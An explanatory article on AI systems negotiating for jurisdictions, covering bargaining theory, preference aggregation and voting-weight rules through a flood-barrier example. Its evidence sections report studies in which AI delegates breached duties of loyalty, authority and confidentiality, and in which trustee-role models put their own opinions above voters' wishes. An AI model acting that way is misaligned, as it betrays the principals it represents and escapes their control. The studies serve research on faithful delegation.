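# Bargaining and conflict between AI delegates representing different populations

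## What it means for an AI to bargain for a population

An AI delegate is an AI system with authority to negotiate, and sometimes to agree, for someone else. People have begun using delegates to handle refund claims and second-hand sales, and some firms and governments are trying them too. A more ambitious arrangement would give each of several jurisdictions (countries, states, regions or cities) a delegate that works from its residents' combined preferences.

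Two provinces share a river that floods. A barrier would cost 60 and be worth 50 to each province. Neither will build it alone, since it would pay 60 for a benefit of 50, but together they would pay 60 for a benefit of 100. Each province sends an AI delegate to settle who pays what.

The population of each province is a principal, the party for whom a delegate acts. The mandate is the set of goals and limits the delegate works under, such as getting the barrier built and paying no more than 45. If the talks fail, neither province pays or gets a barrier, so both gain zero. This outcome is the disagreement point. The surplus is the total gain from a deal over the disagreement point, here 100 − 60 = 40. If the eastern province pays x, it gains 50 − x, and the western province gains 50 − (60 − x), which is x − 10. Both gains are positive for any x between 10 and 50, so every split in that range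 is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Bargaining theory addresses which of these splits the delegates will agree on.

Both provinces want the barrier, but each wants the other to pay for it. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues call such situations mixed-motive and argue that they are common. There are 144 distinct games in which two players each choose between two moves, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because some pair can usually gain by working together, if only against the third.

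A commitment is a binding limit on one's own later choices, and it is credible if others have reason to believe it. Suppose the eastern legislature forbids any payment above 15. If the western delegate believes the law will stand, it should pay 45, because otherwise it goes without something worth 50. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which a driver who can credibly commit to going straight makes the other one swerve. If both drivers commit, they crash. Similarly, if both provinces cap their payments at 15, they raise only 30 of the 60 they need, and both flood. Commitments can also help everyone. A treaty under which the east pays if and only if the west pays removes each side's fear of paying alone.

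### One stakeholder or many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort delegation by how many humans and how many AI systems it involves, which gives four cases:

- One human, one AI system: a resident has an assistant contest a water bill.
- One human, many AI systems: a farmer runs separate systems for irrigation, sales and accounts.
- Many humans, one AI system: a committee jointly directs a single flood-forecasting system.
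- Many humans, many AI systems: the two provinces and their delegates.

Most technical work on catastrophic AI risk up to 2020 dealt with the one-to-one case, but Critch and Krueger doubt that this case will last. Outsiders will want a share in the control of any powerful system. Its creators may disagree over how to use it, and they have reason to sell copies, while rivals have reason to build their own. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, add the pressure to keep up with faster competitors. In their hypothetical scenario, automated companies come to prefer dealing with each other because the deals close faster, and firms that insist on human managers fall behind. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but a province whose neighbours all negotiated in minutes would face the same pressure to automate.

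The barrier talks are a many-to-many case with just two stakeholders only if each province counts as a single stakeholder. Critch and Krueger allow an institution to count as one if it is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized" for an AI system to model it as a single human. They leave when and how an institution meets that standard as an open research question.

A deal can benefit a population overall while harming some of its members. Suppose the barrier's value of 50 to the eastern province combines a gain of 65 for the valley towns with a loss of 15 for fishing villages whose catch it would ruin. If the east pays 30, the province comes out 20 ahead, but the villages are worse off unless the towns compensate them. The deal is a Pareto improvement for the provinces but not for the people who live in them, and some person or procedure had to decide that the gain and the loss net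 out to 50. Each delegate therefore faces a many-to-one problem in representing its own population, as well as the many-to-many problem of bargaining with other delegates. Appointing a governor to give the instructions doesn't remove the many-to-one problem. Critch and Krueger point out that when a committee picks one spokesperson to direct an AI system, the system may still have to model the committee, including how much weight each member carries, to work out what the spokesperson means.

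*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that, in law, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act for them and under their control, and the other person consents. Software does not give this consent. A population's agreement is also harder to establish than one person's, because it has to come through some office or vote in the population's name.

### Degrees of authority

An AI system can advise a human negotiator, who remains free to ignore it. It can negotiate a draft agreement by itself, subject to ratification, such as a vote by a province's legislature. Or it can have the authority to bind its principal, in which case the province must honor whatever the delegate signs.

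There is the least evidence about arrangements that give AI the most authority. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which compares AI advisers, coaches and delegates in a multi-party negotiation, cites a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. Few of those experiments involved any structured handover of decisions.

Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) distinguishes between AI that supports human deliberation, AI that takes part alongside humans, and AI that replaces them. These categories describe who takes part in a negotiation, which is separate from who can sign an agreement. Two AI delegates could negotiate with no human present and still be able to produce only a draft.

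A realistic mandate would probably mix the degrees. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests agents under a mandate with two thresholds. The agent may accept a good enough offer without asking its principal, must never accept a bad enough one, and has to consult its principal about anything in between. The eastern delegate might sign for any share up to 30, consult for a share between 30 and 45, and refuse anything higher. In Liu's tests, consulting the principal uses one of ten turns. For a province, it could require a parliamentary debate, which takes weeks and which the other side can watch. Liu's simulated principals also tighten their limits partway through in 30% of the situations, as a province might after an election.

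### Three links that can fail

A deal can go wrong for the residents if the mandate doesn't reflect what they want, if the delegate doesn't follow the mandate, or if the bargaining between delegates goes badly.

Even if an AI knows every resident's opinion, someone has to decide what representing them means. Political theorists use "delegate" in a narrow sense, for a mouthpiece who acts as constituents would, and contrast it with a trustee, who follows their own judgement of what is best. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models (AI systems trained to predict and produce text) play both roles for a hundred invented American voters. As mouthpieces, the models predicted each voter's choice, while as trustees they estimated how well off a "yes" or a "no" would leave the voter over time and voted for the better option. On average, support for more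 immigration was 59% with the models as mouthpieces and 92% with the models as trustees who gave most weight to the long term. More immigration was also the models' own default position. On questions where experts largely agree, the same change of role moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. A mandate to pursue people's interests thus lets in more of the model's own opinions, good and bad, than a mandate to follow their wishes.

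It is also difficult for an AI delegate to know what its population wants. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six models on choices that Brazilian volunteers made among 67 policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models predicted choices left out of their training data better than a rule that assumed everyone sides with their own camp's candidate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Simulated Koreans built from census data often gave opinions that were too concentrated compared with national surveys, and agents built from real participants in a 2017 deliberative poll failed to reproduce the panel's initial spread of views. The Brazilian models' training on people's actual policy choices may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also set different tasks.

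A delegate can also fail to keep to a good mandate. Liu tested 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 1,435 everyday disputes and sales against a scripted counterparty. Liu checked their conduct against duties that human agents owe under agency law, including loyalty, staying within one's authority and keeping confidences. Depending on the model, between 6% and 75% of episodes had the right outcome and no breach of those three duties. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty.

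Small slips can greatly worsen a delegate's result. When Liu had a careful rule-based agent add one sentence stating its limit, its share of the attainable surplus fell from 70% to nothing, because the counterparty then offered exactly that limit and held to it. An eastern delegate that reveals its limit of 45 should expect to settle at 45. Liu ran the models with reasoning switched off or turned down, and made the counterparty harsher than current AI opponents, so a province using a stronger system might well do better. Even so, the failure plausibly has a general cause. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes it to developers training general-purpose assistants for objectives other than those that strategic delegation requires.

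Two delegates can each follow a sound mandate faithfully and still produce a bad result. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study this with a model in which agents choose the moves and principals have their own payoffs from the outcome. In their opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coast road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both take the coast road, each loses 2. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. Even if the cars' preferences match their passengers' exactly, the passengers therefore do worse on average than they could have.

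The loss can be far larger than that. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays without error, the welfare lost can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the worst and ideal outcomes. They also give an upper limit on the loss, which grows with the mismatch between agents and principals, the agents' individual mistakes and their failure to work together. The limit also includes a term that depends on scale. Even if each delegate ranks every outcome just as its province does, the pair may pick a deal with less total benefit than another, because a ranking doesn't record how much each province cares. This term seems to me the most awkward for populations, since there is no agreed unit for comparing one province's flood damage with another's taxes.

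 The model also assumes one principal per agent, with one set of preferences, so the link from people to mandate lies outside it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) also argues that aligning each agent with its own side does not prevent conflict if the sides' interests diverge. It distinguishes conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where they should not. The barrier talks could go wrong in any of these ways. The delegates could deadlock over the cost, agree on everything but order parts that don't fit, or quickly settle on a design that sends the floodwater to a third province.

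### What evidence there is

No study has tested the whole chain from the preferences of several real populations, through their delegates, to a deal. The nearest attempt is *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public website the researchers built. Each AI agent on the site interviews its user, keeps a memory of their views and joins deliberations while the user is away. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations.

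In Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, although the comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Users could correct what their agents had said for them, but only 8 of 91 ever did. These results are useful warnings about mandates, but Habermolt looks for a consensus within one group, so no agent there holds out for a larger share on behalf of a rival population.

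*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) comes closer to the case of AI delegates for jurisdictions, because its language-model agents represent a city's communities. The agents voted on transport proposals rather than bargaining over them, and they got their communities' views from training data and local statistics, not from residents.

Other evidence covers parts of the chain. Bargaining and voting theory derives outcomes from given preferences and rules, but doesn't establish whether real models behave that way. Tests of representation, like the Brazilian and Korean ones, don't include negotiation. Experiments with AI negotiators do, but the experimenters usually write the negotiators' goals. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, an agent plays a nation and sends one short, non-binding message per round. Its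 points represent the nation's prosperity and influence, but aren't based on the preferences of any population.

Crisis simulations involve higher stakes, though only hypothetical ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with groups of American students who played countries and organisations in four geopolitical exercises, choosing economic, security and political actions of varying severity. The students are a useful human comparison, but neither they nor the models were acting for real governments.

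Research is mixed on how acting through a machine changes people's behaviour. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent in one experiment, while other studies found that delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. Liu cites early field pilots in which agents traded with real money on employees' behalf. In these pilots, the quality of the model affected prices, and the users did not notice.

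## From many people to one mandate, and from many mandates to one vote

Before a delegate can bargain for a province, someone has to turn the residents' preferences into a mandate. Economists use the term aggregation for combining many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. If several delegates then settle a matter by voting, the vote aggregates their positions in turn. Both steps lose information. Most aggregation theory assumes that everyone's preferences are known, so the problems it identifies would remain even if an AI system could predict a population's preferences perfectly.

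### Majority cycles

Suppose the eastern province could deal with its floods by building the barrier (A), widening the river channel (B) or moving houses off the flood plain (C). A third of its people live in each of three areas, and they rank the options as follows:

- Valley towns: A over B over C.
- Fishing villages: B over C over A.
- Hill farms: C over A over B.

The towns and farms prefer A to B, so A beats B by two thirds to one third. The towns and villages prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But the villages and farms prefer C to A, so C also beats A. Whichever option the province picks, two thirds of its people would prefer the same specific alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

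A rival can exploit the cycle. Say the eastern delegate's mandate is to follow the majority whenever the western delegate asks it to choose between two options, and that the loser of each comparison drops out. The western delegate can then get any result it likes by choosing the order:

| First comparison | Winner | Last option introduced | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | B | A | A |
| A or C | C | B | B |
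| A or B | A | C | C |

If the west wants the barrier, it first asks about the channel and the houses. The eastern delegate follows its mandate at every step, and no resident changes their mind.

If dropped options can come back, the west can do even better by charging for each change of plan. Suppose the talks start at A, and the two-thirds majority that prefers each switch is willing to pay a fee of 1 for it. The east pays to move from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A. It ends up with its original plan but has paid 3 in fees, and every resident likes this outcome less than the starting point.

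Cycles don't arise in every negotiation. If the only question is how high to build the barrier, and each resident prefers heights closer to their own favourite, majority preference cannot cycle. The economist Duncan Black proved this for any options that fit on a line in this way. The rankings of the three flood plans have the same pattern as Condorcet's, and Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no such line exists for that pattern.

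Dividing money is much less safe. If the west offers the east's three areas 30 in compensation, and each area cares only about its own share, a majority can overturn any split, because at least one area gets something and the other two can vote to divide that area's share between themselves. A delegate that must follow the majority is therefore most exposed to such reversals when a deal has several parts or several groups to pay.

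### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer voting method wouldn't solve the problem entirely. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures could turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting some modest requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modern version, with five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
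- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

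Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority comparison fails the social ordering condition. Any other way of building a mandate from rankings also fails at least one condition, so a province must choose which one it can best do without.

One possibility is to relax social ordering slightly, by requiring strict preferences to be transitive but not ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, decisions are then controlled by a group whose members each have a veto. The collective prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does, and never when any member prefers y to x. A rival couldn't lead such a delegate through a series of deals, each preferred to the last, and back to the first. But the delegate would have no preference between two deals whenever the veto holders disagreed about them.

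Another option is to give up unrestricted domain, since a province may know in advance that some rankings won't occur. But in the compensation example, every area simply wants more money, and even that severe restriction allows cycles. Giving up independence looks more promising, because it lets a procedure take account of how strongly people feel.

### Why residents may misstate their preferences

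A voting procedure also depends on voters reporting their preferences honestly. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that every serious voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting, and Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* explains that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that always pick a single winner and let voters rank the options in any order. Under such a rule, if at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

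For example, suppose the eastern province first votes between A and B, and then between the winner and C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the first vote and C the second, which is the worst result for the valley towns. If the towns pretend to prefer B to A, B wins the first vote and then beats C, so the towns get their second choice instead of their last.

Replacing ballots with interviews by an AI system would not avoid this problem. Gibbard derived the voting result from a more general theorem about any procedure in which people's actions jointly determine an outcome. Unless the procedure is trivial, someone's best action will sometimes depend on what the others do, so answering honestly will not always serve that person best.

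The theorem doesn't establish how often lying helps. A single resident among a million will rarely change the result, and would need to know a great deal about everyone else to do it deliberately. An association that coaches its members on what to tell the interviewer is a more realistic threat. The problem may be worse in the second aggregation, when a few delegates vote on behalf of whole provinces. Each vote is likely to matter, and the delegates can calculate which misreport would help.

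### Adding up gains

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi instead used people's preferences between gambles, which reveal more than a ranking. Suppose a resident of the valley towns gives the barrier a score of 1 and moving the houses a score of 0. If she has no preference between a widened channel for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the barrier and a 20% chance of moving, the channel scores 0.8. Economists call such scores von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They exist for anyone whose choices between gambles obey the consistency rules of expected utility theory.

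Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which Karni and Weymark (2024) set out in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, has three main conditions. Each person's preferences must obey the rules of expected utility theory, and so must the collective's. The collective must also respect agreement: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so must the collective, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the collective must strictly prefer it too. It follows that the collective ranks gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

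U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. If the individuals' preferences are sufficiently distinct from one another, the weights are all positive and, for a given choice of utility scales, unique.

A delegate with this kind of mandate could compare any two deals, including risky ones, and nobody could lead it round a cycle, but the theorem doesn't settle what the weights should be. The resident's scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 could just as well be 0, 80 and 100, and if her weight were divided by 100 to match, the collective ranking would not change. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone decides how a unit on her scale compares with a unit on a fisherman's. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, but agrees that the theorem supports at most a weighted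 sum of well-being, not the plain sum that utilitarians want.

Greaves mainly discusses a separate objection from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, who doubt that scores derived from gambles measure a person's well-being at all. Greaves replies that this is only a dispute about words, because the term "well-being" was never precise enough to settle it. Whoever is right, a province still needs some way to weigh one resident's gains against another's losses.

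*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) argues that people constantly compare how much others would benefit from something, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. We use a person's situation and what we know of their character to estimate how they would feel. Harsanyi concedes that we should expect significant errors, particularly about people from very different cultural and social backgrounds. Such comparisons are therefore harder between jurisdictions than within them.

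The condition about respecting agreement is also open to question. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are the authority on their own tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. If every resident opposes a barrier because they wrongly believe the river no longer floods, it isn't obvious that a good delegate should oppose it too.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

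The simplest exchange rate gives each person's best option a 1 and their worst a 0. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that adding up these normalised scores is the only method that satisfies a certain weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Their main change is to weaken independence so that the collective ranking can respond to how strongly people feel.

Suppose the three areas of the eastern province score the options like this:

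| | A: barrier | B: channel | C: moving houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley towns | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fishing villages | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hill farms | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the channel now wins regardless of the order in which the west presents the options.

Normalising has a moral drawback. As Karni and Weymark acknowledge, it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being. A villager who would lose her livelihood and a townsman who would lose a pleasant view are both scored from 0 to 1. When there are only two options, everyone with a preference gives one option a 1 and the other a 0, so adding up the scores is the same as taking a majority vote, and all information about how strongly people feel is lost.

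With more options, the result depends on which ones are included. Suppose 60 residents prefer the barrier to the channel and 40 prefer the channel. With only those two options, the barrier wins by 60 to 40. Now add a plan to abandon the valley. The 60 think it is so bad that they rate the barrier 1, the channel 0.9 and abandonment 0. The 40 rate the channel 1, abandonment 0.5 and the barrier 0. The channel now wins by 94 points to 60, although nobody has changed their mind about the channel or the barrier.

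The new option arguably shows that the 60 don't mind the channel much. But adding a plan that the 40 found dreadful would have shrunk their objection to the barrier instead. This is hard to avoid because, according to a remark that Dhillon and Mertens quote, evidence that one person's preference is stronger than another's has to come from comparisons with other alternatives. A rival who can add proposals could exploit this, so a province that normalises should fix the list of options before the talks begin.

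Normalising scores to a 0-to-1 scale also rewards exaggeration. Demski, in *Comparing Utilities*, suggests that the best strategy in the extreme case is to pick a cut-off and give every option above it a 1 and every option below it a 0. An alternative is to rescale each person's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this does most to give everyone an equal say. Equalising variance also penalises exaggeration, because pushing scores to the extremes increases their variance. But Demski notes that it removes the incentive to misreport only if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. After a voting theorist warned about how people would vote strategically under this method, Demski tentatively preferred the simpler 0-to-1 scale in practice.

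### When each jurisdiction casts one vote

Now suppose that three jurisdictions of 100 people each vote on a measure through their delegates. Each delegate follows its own majority:

| Jurisdiction | For | Against | Delegate's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 | 49 | Yes |
| Second | 51 | 49 | Yes |
| Third | 10 | 90 | No |
| Total | 112 | 188 | Passes 2–1 |

The measure passes although 188 of the 300 people oppose it. Every delegate has represented its majority correctly, but the votes don't record that two of the majorities were narrow and the third was very large.

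*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) derives the voting rule that gives citizens the highest expected total utility when each country has one representative and the choice is between change and the status quo. The derivation starts with how much a country's people would gain in total, on average, from a change their representative votes for. If everyone cares equally about the outcome, this gain is the expected margin of supporters over opponents. For example, if 62% of a country typically support a measure when its representative votes yes, the margin is 24% of the population, or 24 people in a jurisdiction of 100.

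Each country's yes vote should be weighted by its expected gain from change, and its no vote by its expected loss. If preferences are independent between countries, change should win when the weighted yes total is larger than the weighted no total. If preferences are linked across borders, one country's vote also carries information about the others, and the best rule is no longer a simple weighted vote.

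The threshold comes from comparing yes and no votes. Suppose that in every country a no vote signals a loss γ times as large as the gain that a yes vote signals. If W is the total weight of all the countries and Y is the weight voting yes, change is worthwhile when Y is greater than γ(W − Y), which means when Y is more than γ/(γ + 1) of W. Change therefore needs a simple majority of the weight if γ = 1, and more than two thirds if γ = 2. Because this fraction depends only on γ, the threshold can be judged separately from the weights.

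If a no vote signals unusually strong opposition in only one country, the best rule may give that country a veto. A veto would protect the third jurisdiction in the example if its opposition were usually as lopsided as 90 to 10. If its margins were usually like everyone else's, the best rule would give all three equal weight and the measure would still pass. Barberà and Jackson's rule sets the weights before anyone knows what a vote will be about, so it can do well on average but badly in a given case.

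### Why population is not enough

Weighting countries by population can leave citizens worse off overall than giving each country one vote, as a small example from Barberà and Jackson shows. Two countries have one citizen each, and a third has three. Every citizen is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others, and gets 1 if their side wins and −1 if it loses. Weights of 1, 1 and 3 let the third country decide everything. But its three citizens often split two to one, so its average margin is only 1.5. Weighting by average margin instead gives 1, 1 and 1.5, which amounts to one vote per country and raises expected total utility from 1.5 to 1.75.

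How fast a country's weight should grow with its population depends on whether its citizens' opinions move together. Barberà and Jackson model this by dividing each country into equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, while different blocks are independent of one another. They consider two extremes:

- **Blocks of a fixed size:** larger countries have more blocks, whose opinions partly cancel out. The expected margin among 100 blocks is about 8 blocks, and among 400 blocks it is about 16. Four times the population therefore earns about twice the weight.
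- **A fixed number of blocks:** larger countries have bigger blocks, not more of them. Four times the population gives four times the expected margin, and so four times the weight.

The first case leads to the square-root rule that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 for the United Nations General Assembly, in which a country's weight grows with the square root of its population. Penrose wanted to give citizens of different countries equal voting power, not to maximise total utility, but the two aims lead to the same weights when countries are large and their citizens' opinions are independent and equally likely to go either way. Barberà and Jackson call this case special and not very realistic. Kirsch (2006) also stresses that the rule assumes independent voters, and studies what happens when they are not independent.

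Barberà and Jackson compared their fixed-size and fixed-number models with two schemes for the Council of the European Union, where each member country has one representative. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries less weight than their share of the population and required 73.9% of the weighted votes. The draft constitution of 2003 made weight proportional to population, with a threshold of 65%. Both schemes had further requirements, which Barberà and Jackson largely set aside. With blocks of one million people, the fixed-size model accounted for 96% of the variation in the Nice weights, compared with 81% for population alone. The draft constitution's weights match the fixed-number model exactly.

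The good fit doesn't show that the Nice weights were right, because that depends on how opinion divides within European countries. Barberà and Jackson suspect that the truth lies between the two models. Each threshold would be best only if people had more to lose from unwanted change than to gain from change they wanted, roughly 3 times as much under Nice and 1.86 times as much under the draft. *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* treats the threshold as ultimately a political choice, since reasonable criteria for setting it conflict.

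AI delegates would complicate the calculation. A country's weight should depend on how closely its delegate's vote tracks its people's interests, so a large country with a careless delegate could deserve less weight than a small one with a good delegate. Simulated citizens whose opinions are too concentrated, as in the Korean study, would also tend to inflate margins, and therefore weights.

Maximising total utility can also hurt small jurisdictions. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, two countries consist of one block each and a third has five. The rule that maximises total utility gives each country one vote. If the third country grows to seven blocks, its weight exceeds the combined weight of the other two, and their votes no longer affect the outcome. Their citizens' expected utility falls from 0.25 to 0, which is no better than deciding by coin toss.

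### Keeping minorities and intensity in view

Delegates could report their full tallies instead of a single yes or no. In the 300-person example, the combined tallies would defeat the measure by 188 to 112. But a tally doesn't record how much each person stands to gain or lose. If each supporter would gain 10 and each opponent would lose 1, the measure would produce a total gain of 1,120 and a total loss of 188, and the two-to-one vote would have reached the better result by accident. Jurisdictions would also be tempted to overstate their margins, so the others would need a way to check them.

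Linking decisions gives delegates a reason to be more honest. Barberà and Jackson point to work by Alessandra Casella on voting rules for a series of decisions, and by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein on bundling decisions. For instance, each delegate could have a stock of votes to use over a year. The third jurisdiction could cast several of its votes on the measure that 90 of its people oppose, but would have fewer left for other issues.

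A jurisdiction's mandate could describe a range of acceptable deals instead of a single value. Suppose the eastern province's valley towns gain 65 from the barrier and its fishing villages lose 15. The towns pay the province's whole share of the cost, x, and pay the villages c in compensation. Both groups at least break even if c is at least 15 and x + c is no more than 65. A delegate with these two limits can still bargain over the price, but it can't sign a deal that leaves the villages worse off. If the mandate stated only the net value of 50, the delegate couldn't tell which deals would do that.

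A province could also set protected minimums, such as a level of income or flood safety below which no community may fall. The philosopher John Rawls went further and judged a society mainly by how well off its worst-off members are. Harsanyi explains that Rawls's standard requires comparing how well off people are, whereas adding up utilities requires comparing how much they gain or lose. Rawls's later work avoided part of the difficulty of such comparisons by looking at the basic goods people have, and a province could likewise define its minimums in money or metres of floodwater.

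However, minimums can prevent agreements that would benefit every group. Sen proved that Arrow's unrestricted domain and weak Pareto conditions conflict with giving each person a private sphere where their own preference prevails. If the villages decide what happens at the river mouth and the farms decide what happens on the hillsides, each may insist on something that leaves both worse off than a package deal would. Letting protected groups waive their protection by agreement would help.

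Finally, a jurisdiction could send several delegates. Barberà and Jackson note that changing the number of representatives can have the same effect as changing the weights, but that smaller districts don't always improve matters. A union is a direct democracy if it has a single district or if each person is a district, but the arrangements in between lose information. The result also depends on how each jurisdiction chooses its delegates. If the three jurisdictions in the example each send ten delegates in proportion to opinion, the votes are 5–5, 5–5 and 1–9, and the measure fails by 19 to 11. If each jurisdiction instead has ten districts that all mirror its overall split, the votes are 10–0, 10–0 and 0–10, and the measure passes by the same two-to-one margin as before.

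## How bargaining theory divides the gains, and why a population may appoint a tough delegate

The flood barrier costs 60 and is worth 50 to each province, so any split in which the eastern province pays between 10 and 50 leaves both better off. A mandate that values the barrier correctly doesn't determine which of these splits the delegates will choose. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposed a rule for choosing one, and gave state trading between two nations as an example of where it might apply.

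### The Nash solution

Nash's rule selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the eastern province pays x, the product is

(50 − x)(x − 10).

The product of the two gains is largest at x = 30, where each province gains 20 and the product is 400. At x = 25, the gains would be 25 and 15, with a product of 375. Whenever the parties can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount, the rule gives them equal gains.

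Nash derived the product from four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** no other available deal would give both parties more.
- **Symmetry:** if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain the same amount.
- **Independence:** removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the outcome. (Arrow's condition of almost the same name is a different requirement.)
- **Free choice of scale:** multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number doesn't change the outcome.

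The proof starts with the deal whose gains have the largest product, and rescales both parties' utilities so that each gain counts as 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a deal and the original one would have a larger product. If the parties could choose any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less, efficiency and symmetry would lead them to 1 each. In the real negotiation only some of those pairs may be available, but 1 each is among them, so by independence it is also the real outcome.

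Nash doesn't discuss population, but his model implies that a small jurisdiction counts for as much as a large one, because rescaling one side's gains doesn't change the deal. Suppose the eastern province has ten million residents and the western province has a hundred thousand. If the eastern mandate counted the total benefit to residents instead of the average, every gain in it would be ten million times larger, but the product of the two provinces' gains would peak at the same deal. Each province pays 30, so a western resident pays a hundred times as much as an eastern resident and gains a hundred times as much. Barberà and Jackson's voting weights, by contrast, generally grow with population, so a large jurisdiction may prefer to settle a matter by vote, and a small one by bargaining.

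Rescaling is different from wanting the barrier more relative to money. If the barrier were worth 58 to the east, the surplus would be 48 and the east would pay 34. Size can also change the disagreement point, sometimes to the larger party's disadvantage. If the barrier were worth 80 to the east, the east would build it alone for 60 rather than go without. The west would then have no reason to pay, since it could expect its benefit of 50 for free.

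Risk aversion also reduces a delegate's share. Suppose the eastern delegate's utility is the square root of its gain, so that it finds a sure gain of 10 as good as an even chance of 40 or nothing. Nash's rule then gives the east 13.3 of the surplus and the west 26.7. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which both sides choose how tough to be and toughness always risks a breakdown. Identical players split the surplus equally, but a player who is more risk-averse than the other gets less.

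Other reasonable conditions lead to other divisions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced part of Nash's list of conditions and derived a different unique solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the barrier talks the two rules agree, because each province could gain at most 40. But if a law forbade the east to pay less than 30, the east could gain at most 20. It would still pay 30 under Nash's rule, but 36.7 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Governments that told their delegates to divide the gains fairly would have to agree on which rule they meant.

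### Taking turns to make offers

Nash's theory doesn't describe how the parties arrive at a deal. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a procedure in which one party makes an offer and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer in the next round. Delay is costly. A party with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, values a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain now. If the party that makes the first offer has discount factor d₁ and the other has d₂, the first party's share of the surplus is

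(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

Each offer gives the other side exactly what it would gain, after discounting, by waiting a round and making its own offer. If both provinces have a discount factor of 0.9 and the east goes first, the east gets about 21 of the 40. If the west's discount factor is 0.8 instead, the east gets 28.6 and pays 21.4. The western delegate accepts a gain of 11.4 because, if it rejected the offer, it would gain 14.3 one round later, which is worth 11.4 to it now.

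Rubinstein also considered the case where each side bears a fixed cost for each round. The side with the lower cost gets the whole surplus if it makes the first offer, and the surplus minus its own cost for one round if it goes second. A province with the rainy season approaching, or a government that wants a deal before an election, is therefore in a weak position.

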